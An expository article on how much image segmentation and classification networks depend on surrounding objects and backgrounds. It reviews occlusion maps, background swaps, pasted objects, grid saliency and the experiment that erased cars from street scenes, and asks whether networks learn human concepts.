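# How much image segmentation networks depend on surrounding objects, and whether the concepts they learn are human ones

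## What context and concepts mean for an image network

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a category label, such as road, sky or person, to every pixel of an image. Neural networks now do this for driving systems, robots and medical imaging. Researchers have spent years testing how much a network's label for one object depends on what else is in the picture. In the best-known study, *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased the cars from street photographs and found that a network then confused road with sidewalk. A network that relies on cars to identify the road may have no real concept of a road.

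### What goes in and what comes out

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns the whole grid into a list of scores, one for each category it can name. A segmentation network produces a list like that for each pixel, and the pixel gets the label with the highest score. People choose the categories in advance. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark collection of photographs, has 20 kinds of object. ADE20K, a harder one, has 150 categories, including countable things such as chairs and shapeless "stuff" such as sky. The network labels two overlapping pedestrians as one region of "person". Telling them apart is a separate task called instance segmentation. Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) describe a third task, panoptic segmentation, which combines the two, in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*.

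Segmentation networks are closely related to classifiers. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) started from networks that already classified whole photographs. The last layers of such a classifier discard all information about position, so they rewrote those layers as filters that slide across the image, which produced a coarse map of scores instead of a single list. They then enlarged the map to full size and trained the network further on photographs that people had labelled pixel by pixel. Later systems mostly keep this outline, with a pretrained part (the backbone) that turns the image into numerical features and a smaller part that turns the features into labels.

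The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Suppose the true sidewalk in a small image covers 100 pixels. The network labels 90 pixels as sidewalk, and 70 of those are right. The combined area is 100 + 90 − 70 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 70/120, or about 0.58. If the image has 10,000 pixels, the network has mislabelled 50 of them. Its pixel accuracy is therefore 99.5%, even though it did badly on the sidewalk. Averaging IoU over all categories gives mean IoU (mIoU), which papers often print as a percentage.

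Imprecise outlines lower IoU only slightly. When Shelhamer and colleagues shrank the true labels eightfold and enlarged them again, the result still scored 96.4% against the original. So if an edit to an image makes IoU fall sharply for some category, the network has probably mislabeled a large area rather than just blurred an outline.

### How the rest of the picture gets into a label

Context is everything in an image outside the object or region being identified. In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues call it "a statistical property of the world we live in". They separate local context, which is whatever lies right around an object, from global context, which is whatever the scene contains anywhere. In a picture that is otherwise all sky, a small dark shape is more likely a bird than a television. Small patches often need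 context to be identified, since a few grey pixels can belong to a road, a wall or an elephant.

The oldest way for a network to use context is through the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given output. Convolutional networks use small filters, each of which combines a few neighbouring values. With one layer of 3-by-3 filters, each result depends on a 3-by-3 window. A second layer widens the window to 5 by 5, and the window grows much faster if some layers reduce the resolution. In the main network of Shelhamer and colleagues, the final window is 404 pixels wide, so a car up to about 200 pixels away can affect the label of a patch of tarmac.

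In practice the outer parts of the window count for little. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an output moves when each input pixel changes slightly. Central pixels reach the output along many paths through the layers and outer pixels along few, so influence falls off in a bell curve. The theoretical window grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective one grows only with the square root of that number. In a network that they trained on street scenes, the theoretical window was 505 pixels wide. The effective one had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after it, which is roughly 7% of the theoretical area. (This measure covers only slight changes. Erasing a whole car is not slight, so distant objects may matter more than these numbers suggest.)

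Designers treated the short reach as a defect and built ways around it. The simplest is to pool features over the whole image. Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015), in *ParseNet*, averaged a layer's features across the image and attached the result to the features at every location. In one example, a purely local network labels a large part of a cat as bird, and adding the pooled vector corrects the error, presumably because the image as a whole strongly indicates a cat. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, pooled at four scales, from the whole image down to a 6-by-6 grid of regions. They were motivated by errors such as an earlier network's labelling of a boat as a car. The boat's shape resembled a car's, but cars are seldom on rivers. On ADE20K, their baseline reached a mean IoU of 37.23%, a single whole-image average raised it to 40.07%, and the best four-scale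 version with the same backbone reached 41.68%. These gains of a few points are a fair measure of how much context helped a network of that period, and differences of that size decided competitions on the benchmark.

Attention removes the distance limit altogether. Strudel, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Segmenter*, cut the image into square patches and gave each patch a vector of numbers. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they combine as

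$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. In words, each patch's new vector includes a weighted average of the values of all patches, and the weights depend on how well its query matches their keys. A 512-by-512 image in 16-pixel patches has 1,024 of them, and from the very first layer each can draw on the other 1,023. Strudel and colleagues reached 53.63% on ADE20K, 5.3 points above the best convolutional network, and credit part of the gain to global context. Kerssies and colleagues later stripped away most of the special machinery around such a network, including a convolutional add-on meant to restore local processing, and lost little accuracy when the backbone was large and well pretrained. In a design like theirs, training alone settles how far a patch's label depends on distant parts of the picture.

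Segmentation scores have kept rising, and *The Missing Point in Vision Transformers for Universal Image Segmentation* (2025) reports 63.6% on ADE20K. Some of the classic experiments on context used networks that scored about 20 points lower, so their results may not apply to current systems.

Shelhamer and colleagues ran an early check of how much a segmentation network actually uses context by blanking out parts of PASCAL images. Their network scored 84.8% on the object categories with everything visible, 81.0% with the background blanked, and 19.8% with the objects blanked. A new network trained only on images with the objects blanked reached 37.8%. Some of that score comes from the outline of the blanked area, because a network trained on silhouettes alone scored 29.1%, so the surroundings added perhaps nine points. The outline probably raised the 81.0% score too. Even so, the object's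 own pixels clearly contributed most of the first network's accuracy, and context contributed some.

### What a good predictor does with context

Training leads a network to use context because context can improve its predictions. In an invented example, a grey strip in a street photograph is equally likely to be road or sidewalk, judging by its pixels alone. If strips near cars are road nine times in ten, then seeing cars near this one raises the best estimate of the probability of road from 50% to 90%.

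Training pushes the network towards giving road a probability of 90%. The usual penalty at each pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. On strips like this one, the penalty per pixel is 0.69 for an even split and averages 0.33 for 90% on road. The penalty doesn't depend on where the information came from. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the ideal result of such training as a predictor derived from the probability of the label given the input. For a segmentation network, the input is the whole picture, including the cars.

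Now suppose the strip has a kerb and paving joints, and its pixels favour sidewalk by 99 to 1. The cars still favour road by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sidewalk})}{P(\text{road})} = \frac{99}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = 11$$

Odds of 11 to 1 are a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, compared with 99% without the cars. The cars barely change the probability for the clear strip, although they settled the ambiguous one. This calculation assumes that road and sidewalk start out equally likely, and that the look of each surface does not depend on whether cars are near.

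Using context can go wrong in two ways. First, the network can give context too much weight. Suppose it treats three parked cars as independent clues, each favouring road by 9 to 1. Together they favour road by 729 to 1, so the probability that the clear strip is sidewalk drops to 12% and its label flips to road. But the clues aren't independent, because one road explains all three cars. Second, the statistics can change. In a district where drivers park on the sidewalk, a strip near cars might be road only three times in ten. A network trained in the first city would still give an ambiguous strip there a 90% chance of being road, even though it weighed the evidence correctly for the city it learned from.

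Using context is a fault only when a network gives it too much weight or relies on it where the statistics it learned no longer hold. Erasing the cars should make even a perfect predictor less confident that the ambiguous strip is road. A changed output is therefore weak evidence of a fault on its own, but much stronger evidence when the pixels alone made the label clear.

### When context becomes a shortcut

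*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the fault its usual name. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test images resembling the training images but fails when conditions change. The paper's standard example is a network that classifies cows well on grass but fails on a cow at the beach. In a toy experiment, a small network was trained on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It learned the positions, scored well on similar images, and did no better than chance once the positions no longer matched. The experimenters intended it to use shape, as people would, but nothing in the training images favoured shape over position.

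*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing between optimisation algorithms, defines a shortcut more strictly. It splits the input into a core cue and a spurious cue. The spurious cue adds information about the answer beyond the core cue during training, but not after deployment. Most visual context fits this definition badly, since cars remain informative about roads in nearly every city. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) better describes the ordinary case, in which neighbouring things usually share a class, and this "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions".

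Researchers disagree about how to describe the effects of background on recognition. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) notes that they are often framed as shortcut learning. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to dismissing every regular pairing of object and background as spurious. They test two photographs on CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP labels a tight crop around a car "plug" but labels the full picture correctly as "car". It labels a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence but labels the full picture "tennis ball". They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained one classifier on objects alone and another on backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier had missed, so suppressing the background would discard a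 lot of useful information.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates justified reliance on a cue from excess reliance, using artificial data for which the optimal classifier is known. It defines shortcut bias as the model's reliance on a cue minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. When two cues are correlated, some reliance on the less predictive one is optimal and doesn't count as bias. Hermann and colleagues then made the less predictive cue easier to extract, for instance by amplifying it. Linear models stayed close to the optimum, but networks with nonlinear layers relied too much on the easy cue, and deeper networks did so more. In a version with images, a standard convolutional network relied more on the colour of a large shape than on the colour of a small one, even when the small shape's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds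 are usually larger than objects, so the researchers suspect that area explains part of networks' reliance on context. Excess reliance is harder to measure in real photographs because nobody knows the optimal classifier for them.

### What it takes to represent a concept

None of this settles what a network has learned. Freiesleben asks what concepts do, which avoids the old dispute over what they are. Someone who has a concept can decide fairly well which things it applies to and can use it in tasks. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers correctly but fail on negative ones. A concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" is a human concept now but was not a century ago.

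He sets two tests for whether a part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Sidewalks show why both tests are necessary. A unit might be active on every sidewalk but fail the second test because switching it off changes no labels. Another unit might be active only on cars, yet switching it off could ruin the sidewalk labels because the network used cars to find sidewalks. This unit passes the second test for sidewalks but fails the first, and it would be odd to call it the network's concept of a sidewalk.

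Accurate labels do not answer the question either, because a classifier can reach them in several ways. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes, and lists four kinds of feature it could use:

- definitional features, such as the shape that makes something a shoe
- likely cues that people also use, such as laces
- likely cues that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters
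- spurious features, which hold only in the particular dataset, such as a colour or a background

Context can fit more than one category in this list. He counts background conditions as spurious features, which is right for a studio backdrop that happened to appear behind all the shoes. But cars beside a road are like the laces, a likely cue that people also use. A network that relies on them may be giving a human cue too much weight, which is a different failing from learning a cue that people don't use.

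That leaves two questions, which need different experiments. The first is what the output depends on, which can be tested by changing the image and comparing the labels. The second is what the network represents internally, which requires measuring its parts and, under Freiesleben's second test, removing them. Answering one does not answer the other. A network could have an excellent internal detector for sidewalks and still produce labels that contradict it whenever cars are nearby. Another network's sidewalk labels could be unaffected by cars because they depend on a grain in the concrete that no person has ever noticed.

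## Covering, replacing and adding parts of an image

### Occlusion maps

The simplest way to find out what a label depends on is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They wanted to know whether the network located the object or just used its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct category and the most likely label. Plotting the probabilities by position gives an occlusion map, in which the lowest values show where covering the image most reduced the probability of the correct category.

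One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. That label is hardly a mistake, since the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the probability changed most when the square covered the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects, but they showed only three examples, which is too few to tell how often context matters.

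*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the measure as a formula:

$$\phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

Here $f$ is the network's score for a category, $x$ is the image, and $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the image with patch $p$ replaced. A large value proves that the score depends on what the patch changed, in this one image, with everything else visible. A small value is much weaker evidence that the score doesn't depend on it. For example, if any one of three parked cars is enough for a network to identify the road, covering one car changes nothing because two remain, so the map makes all three look unimportant.

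The patch itself is a bigger problem, because photographs rarely contain flat grey squares. A score may fall because the patch makes the picture unusual, even if the covered part didn't matter. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels skews predictions towards unrelated categories and makes it harder for the network to use the parts still visible. LIME, a popular method that scores parts of an image by hiding them, then gave explanations indistinguishable from random ones. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a network still gave a category a score of 0.38 when most of the image was black.

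Several methods partly remedy this problem. Zintgraf and colleagues filled the patch with values that are likely given the rest of the image, which requires a model that predicts those values well. Shetty and colleagues erased whole objects and painted in plausible background. A vision transformer handles an image as a set of patches, so it can leave some out, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduces the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) keeps the fill unchanged and corrects the network's skewed outputs afterwards.

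In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) measured how much the way an image is hidden can affect a classifier's response. The test used 72 classifiers and pairs of pictures that showed the same object on different backgrounds. Both pictures in a pair began as the same blurred image and came into view gradually, either all over at once or region by region. The response was the gap between the classifier's scores for the two pictures, averaged over the stages. Revealing the pictures region by region raised the response by nearly 80%, although both methods ended with the same pictures. The part of the response in the same direction as the final gap barely changed. The increase came from gaps in the opposite direction, and especially from pairs whose final gap was negligible. Rankings of the classifiers by total response hardly agreed between the two methods, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26. Ranking networks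 by their reaction to hidden regions may therefore mostly measure how they react to the method used to hide them.

### Swapping the background

Replacing the background with a real one avoids flat patches. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) regrouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, to make ImageNet-9. They cut the objects out with an automatic tool and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They also made pictures with the object missing. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, after three kinds of training. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

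| Test images | Trained on about 45,000 photographs | Trained on four times as many photographs | Trained on about 45,000 pictures with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
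| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| Background, with the object's outline filled in black | 42.2% | 55.8% | 26.7% |
| Background, with a black box over the object | 32.9% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| Background, with strips of background over the object | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

For the network with the most training data, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 20.7 points, from 96.3% to 75.6%. But accuracy falls by 6.4 points even when the new background comes from an image of the same class, so rough edges and other traces of editing may explain that part of the drop. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on backgrounds by the remaining 14.3 points, which they call the background gap. Both sets of composites have the same kind of edges, a control that occlusion maps lack, so the gap is good evidence that the kind of background affects the label.

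The gap does not show how much reliance on the background is too much, since even an ideal predictor would lose some accuracy on random backgrounds. Part of the loss comes from false clues in the new backgrounds rather than from missing ones. The same network scored 84.1% with objects on black, 8.5 points higher than on random backgrounds, even though black backgrounds are unusual.

Two other figures from the study are less alarming than they sound. The researchers report that 87.5% of objects are vulnerable to a misleading background, but they count an object as vulnerable if even one of the many backgrounds tried makes the classifier name the background's class. The most misleading insect background fooled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects. The researchers also report that about 35% of images require the background, meaning that the network trained on the smaller set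 was right about the full photograph and wrong about the object on a random background. Some of those objects might have been recognisable with no background.

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. This large drop fits the view that backgrounds contain useful information.

### Pasting in an object that doesn't belong

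Swapping the background changes everything around an object at once. In an earlier paper, *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) added just one object to a scene and left the rest alone. They tested object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. In their main example, they cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and called it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book when the elephant was in some positions, and changed its label for a chair to "couch".

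To measure how common this is, the researchers slid a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. At each position they matched the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes from before the paste and averaged the overlap, lowering the score if an object was missing or renamed. The average fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, but often the pasted object was covering something. At positions where it overlapped none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5%. (Under the strictest threshold, 0.99, it was 22.4%, but that counts tiny shifts in a box.) Distant effects are therefore real, but much rarer than the elephant pictures suggest.

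Even those distant effects have more than one possible cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pasting creates abrupt edges of a kind the network may never have seen. They also describe a cause unrelated to context, which is that detectors discard a box if it overlaps too much with a more confident one. If the pasted object makes one box disappear, another box that the first had suppressed can reappear, and a chain of such changes can reach objects far away. Semantic segmentation has no boxes to discard, so this cause does not apply to it.

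The researchers favour another explanation, feature interference, in which the features a detector uses for one object also contain information from its surroundings. They tested this on a picture of a half-hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged. Also blanking the pixels around the cat inside the box changed it to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". This last step proves that distant pixels can affect the label, but it is odd evidence about context, because real photographs don't show cats against random noise.

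### Grid saliency: the least context that keeps a label

The networks in these tests produce one label for a picture or a list of boxes. For a segmentation network, the natural question is which part of the context it needs to label a particular region. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) treats this as an optimisation problem. The method keeps the chosen object visible, replaces everything else with a flat colour, and then restores the least context needed for the network to give the object its original label as confidently as before.

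Let $R$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. Let $M$ be a map of values from 0 (flat colour) to 1 (original context), and let $\tilde{x}_M$ be the resulting picture, in which the object itself always stays intact. The method looks for

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R \circ \max\left(f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x}_M),\, 0\right) \rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

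where $f_c$ gives the score of class $c$ at each pixel and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term charges for every bit of context restored, at a price set by $\lambda$. The second is the average shortfall in the class score inside the region, compared with the full image. A piece of context stays only if it restores more score than it costs. If the object alone is enough, the map is empty.

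An occlusion map shows which parts of an image a network needs when everything else is visible, while grid saliency shows which parts are enough for its prediction. With the three parked cars, any one of which is enough to identify the road, grid saliency would keep one car and discard the other two. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the network ignored those two.

The researchers first tested the method where they knew the right answer, on small grey pictures of handwritten digits with one texture behind the upper half and another behind the lower half. In one version, a particular texture appeared if and only if a particular digit was present. In a weaker version, the texture always appeared with that digit but sometimes with others too. Networks trained on these pictures segmented the digit worse once the link was broken, so they had learned to use the texture. In both versions,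 grid saliency placed over 90% of its context map in the half with the planted texture. Three methods based on gradients, which estimate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, did about as well as guessing between the halves. This is better validation than most explanation methods get, although a texture that fills half the picture is easier to find than a bicycle across the street.

Hoyer and colleagues then applied the method to a network called DeepLabv3+, using 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs taken from cars. For riders, the important context was mainly the bicycle, although roads, plants and buildings surround riders more often. For cars it was the road, the sidewalk and other cars, and for bicycles it was the sidewalk more than the road.

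Mislabelled objects had different maps. Bicycles made up 22% of the important context for correctly labelled riders but 10% for riders mislabelled as "person", while the share of buildings rose from 11% to 24%. The bicycle share was 3% for correctly labelled pedestrians and 18% for those mislabelled as "rider". In one picture, the network labelled the upper body of a pedestrian with a stroller as a rider, and the map highlighted the person's arms and the stroller's handles, which presumably looked like handlebars.

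The reliance on bicycles is easy to defend, since a rider is by definition a person riding something. The comparison of right and wrong labels is weaker than it looks because it compares different objects, and the riders labelled "person" may have had less of their bicycle in view. The flat colour is as unfamiliar here as the grey square was in 2013, so some of the restored context may help only by making the picture look normal again. That is a harder way to explain one example, in which a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse but changed the label to "cow" when the researchers removed the context. A strange fill would more often spoil a correct label than fix a wrong one.

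### How newer classifiers compare

Researchers still use ImageNet-9, so there are newer results to set beside the 2020 figures. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests image encoders pretrained on pictures with captions, including one trained in the style of CLIP. Scores are comparable only between classifiers trained on the same set of categories, because a classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories has a smaller gap than one trained on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues noticed this difference in 2020 but could not fully explain it.

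| Network | Classifier trained on | Own-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 1,000 categories | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, base size | 1,000 categories | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large size | 1,000 categories | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| CLIP-style encoder (2026) | nine classes | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |

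Among classifiers trained on 1,000 categories, the error rate on random backgrounds has fallen from about 24% to 10%. ResNet-50, the best of the five such networks in 2020, had a gap of 6.0 points, and the others had gaps of up to 13.6. Newer networks are much better at recognising pasted objects on any background, but their accuracy still varies by about five or six points with the kind of background.

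Changing the model's design narrows the gap further. Aniraj and colleagues built a model with two stages. The first sees the whole image and selects the regions that belong to the object, and the second classifies the object from those regions alone. This reduced the gap to 2.4 points, with 97.5% accuracy on unedited images, compared with 98.1% for DINOv2 of the same size. That loss of 0.6 points is far smaller than the loss from training on random backgrounds in 2020. The remaining gap may come from the first stage, where the background can still influence which regions are selected.

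Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for the backgrounds that most reduce classifiers' accuracy. Li combined each of eight kinds of object with each of eight kinds of background, used 20 of 40 classifiers to find the hardest way to pair them, and tested the other 20 on new photographs. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The drop was 4.6 points for classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet images and 7.2 points for the rest.

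Li also checked whether pasting alone affected the classifiers, by cutting out each object and pasting it back onto its own surroundings. For six of the 20 classifiers in the second half, this changed the number of correct answers by more than eight in 800, so Li left them out of the main result. Including them gives nearly the same drop.

Accuracy fell most for airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Trucks rarely appear with the sea, but 37% of airplane pictures in the collection that supplied the photographs also contain a building, so an unusual combination doesn't obviously explain the airplane result. Perhaps a busy facade makes the outline of a plane hard to pick out. If so, a background can lower accuracy without giving a false clue about the object's category, and part of the drop is due to clutter.

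*How Far Is Too Far?* grades how well objects fit their backgrounds on a scale, rather than sorting backgrounds into fitting and unfitting. The researchers pasted objects into 1,137 scenes and ranked each object by how far its category is from that of the object it replaced. For all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points from the nearest categories to the farthest. The trend remained after controlling for the object's size and position and for visible edges. The distances came from the weights of trained classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of words gave curves of a different shape. The steady decline therefore holds for relatedness as classifiers encode it, which may differ from how people judge it.

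The same study examined the image patches inside a vision transformer when it misclassified an object. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patches carried evidence of the object. In other errors, many patches pointed to the right category, but the network lost that information when it combined them into one label. The right answer was still among its top five in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule that sometimes promoted the second choice, based on how tightly its supporting patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune it. A segmentation network labels each location separately instead of combining the patches into one label, so background reliance measured on classifiers may overstate the problem for segmentation.

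## Removing cars and other objects: the 2019 test

Shetty and colleagues tested segmentation networks more directly, by erasing whole objects from photographs and checking how well the networks still labelled everything else. They posted the study in 2018 and presented it in 2019 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. They counted only the other objects in the picture as context, not the lighting or the type of scene, and they did not look inside the networks.

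### How to erase a car

The method needs photographs in which people have already outlined the objects. To erase the cars from a photograph, the researchers widened the outline of every car slightly and deleted everything inside. An inpainting network then filled the holes with plausible background. The widening matters because an outline can miss the edge of an object, and a leftover strip of bumper might reveal that a car was there. *Inst-Inpaint* (2023), another method for removing objects, also widens its outlines to capture the objects better.

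The inpainting network came from earlier work by the same three researchers. They trained it without reference to the networks under test, so it could not have learned edits that fool them. It filled large holes poorly, since it had to generate most of the picture, so they erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the image. In ADE20K they also did not erase "stuff" such as sky and road. That left 90 kinds of object to erase, and they measured the effect on all 140 categories in their version of the dataset.

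The test removes all the cars at once, so the network can't rely on a remaining car in place of a hidden one, as it can with grey patches. But vans and trucks are separate classes from cars in ADE20K, so a van may still be parked at the kerb.

### Keyboards without monitors

The researchers began with a classifier that reports which objects a photograph contains. They trained it on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. Let $S_i$ be the classifier's score for object $i$, and let $I - i$ be the image $I$ with that object erased. If the classifier responds mainly to the object itself, it should score $I - i$ no higher than any version of the picture in which the object remains and something else is missing. The worst-case violation rate is the share of images in which this fails for at least one other object $j$:

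$$V^{\min}(i) = \frac{\#\{I \text{ containing } i : \min_{j \neq i} S_i(I - j) < S_i(I - i)\}}{\#\{I \text{ containing } i\}}$$

A milder version, $V^{\text{mean}}$, replaces the minimum with the average score over all the pictures in which the object remains.

In a photograph of a keyboard and monitors, the classifier's keyboard score was 1.99 with only the monitors erased and 4.67 with only the keyboard erased. The formula $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ into a probability, which gives 88% for the first picture and 99% for the second. The classifier therefore detected the keyboard without the monitors, but it also gave a near-certain probability to a keyboard that was no longer there. In a picture of a sink, it missed the sink when the objects that usually surround it were absent, with a probability of 32%, and wrongly detected a sink when the sink was gone, with a probability of 65%.

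Averaged over the 80 categories, the violation rate was 34% by the worst-case measure and 24% by the milder one. For the computer mouse, the worst-case rate was over 90%. The mouse classifier still had an average precision of 0.88, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it ranks photographs with a mouse above those without one. Testing on ordinary photographs can't reveal this problem, because mice appear beside keyboards and monitors in those too. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high average precision and few violations. These animals look like nothing else in the collection, while a mouse is a small, plain object that is hard to recognise without its surroundings.

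The 34% worst-case rate partly measures how crowded the pictures are, because a photograph with ten other objects gives the classifier ten chances to fail, while one with two gives it only two. The milder rate of 24% doesn't have this flaw. The erased areas also differ in size, since removing the monitors alters far more of the picture than removing the mouse. The classifier worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels, in which a mouse may be only a few pixels wide, so even an ideal predictor might rate a mouse as more likely on a full desk with no visible mouse than on a bare desk with a grey speck. However, both pictures in each comparison are edited, so the mere presence of editing traces can't explain a violation.

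### Roads without cars

For segmentation, the researchers used UPerNet, a convolutional network that reached a mean IoU of 0.377 on ADE20K. They erased one kind of object $j$ at a time and measured how the IoU of every other category $i$ changed in the rest of the picture. The measure is

$$AR(i, j) = \frac{\#\{I \text{ containing } i \text{ and } j : |\Delta \text{IoU}_{ij}| \geq \alpha\}}{\#\{I \text{ containing } i \text{ and } j\}}$$

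where $\Delta \text{IoU}_{ij}$ is the change in the IoU of $i$ after erasing $j$, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. A value of 0.22 for sidewalk and car would mean that erasing the cars changed the sidewalk's IoU by at least $\alpha$ in 22% of the photographs that contain both. The paper does not give the value of $\alpha$, which is a pity, because a change of one point and a change of twenty would mean very different things.

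Erasing the cars affected the network's segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. Erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in half of the images, often because the network relabelled the pot as a trash can. Shetty and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can. They consider the link between cars and sidewalks undesirable, and possibly catastrophic in a self-driving car.

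In the paper's opening example, the network labels the road correctly when a car is present, but labels part of it as sidewalk when the car is erased, although the scene has no sidewalk. The car therefore seems to have served mainly as evidence for road, rather than for sidewalk as the paper's title suggests. Mistaking road for sidewalk lowers the IoU of both, which may be why the two percentages are so close. For example, suppose an image has 300 pixels of road and 100 of sidewalk, all labelled correctly. If 100 road pixels switch to sidewalk after the edit, the road's IoU falls to 200/300, or 0.67, and the sidewalk's falls to 100/200, or 0.50. The network still labels all of the real sidewalk correctly, so a large drop in the sidewalk's IoU could occur even if the network recognises sidewalks well but has trouble with empty roads.

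Other networks showed the same effect. In the supplement, Shetty and colleagues tested four ready-made networks with mean IoUs from 0.324 to 0.420 and found that erasing cars affected the segmentation of the sidewalk in 18% to 22% of images. The most accurate of the four was also the most sensitive, at 22%. All of them are convolutional networks trained on the same collection, so they are less independent than they may look.

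In the preprint's abstract, Shetty and colleagues wrote that sidewalk segmentation "relies heavily on" cars. In the published abstract, they wrote that it "is very sensitive to" the presence of cars. The new wording is somewhat better, but removing every car changed the sidewalk's IoU by less than the threshold in 78% of the images.

### Are the missing cars really to blame?

AR doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. If erasing the cars harmed the sidewalk labels in 15 images out of 100 and improved them in seven, AR would be 22%, the same as if it had harmed all 22. In the test, erasing lamps improved the labelling of ceiling lights, and erasing armchairs improved the labelling of chairs and sofas, presumably because the network had been confusing similar things. The researchers also plotted the average change in IoU for each pair, and most of the changes were losses. So the 22% is probably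 mostly harm, but it is an upper limit on how often the harm occurred.

The inpainting is a more serious worry, because the network may be reacting to odd texture in the filled hole and not to the absence of a car. Inpainting can also add something new to the picture, so *OmniPaint* (2025) scores object removal with one penalty for object-like shapes in the filled area and another for fillings that don't match their surroundings.

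Shetty and colleagues reply that the table of AR values is sparse, with high values for a few pairs of categories and values near zero for most. They argue that if editing traces disrupted the segmentation network, every removal would affect the labels. This rules out a general disturbance, but a disturbance that depends on where the hole is would also produce a sparse table. Cars stand on the road, often right beside the sidewalk, so the filled hole often borders both surfaces, and the inpainting network has to generate more of them. By contrast, the hole left by a painting on a bedroom wall doesn't border the carpet. The outline of a car also leaves out most of its shadow, so the shadow may remain on the road after the car is removed.

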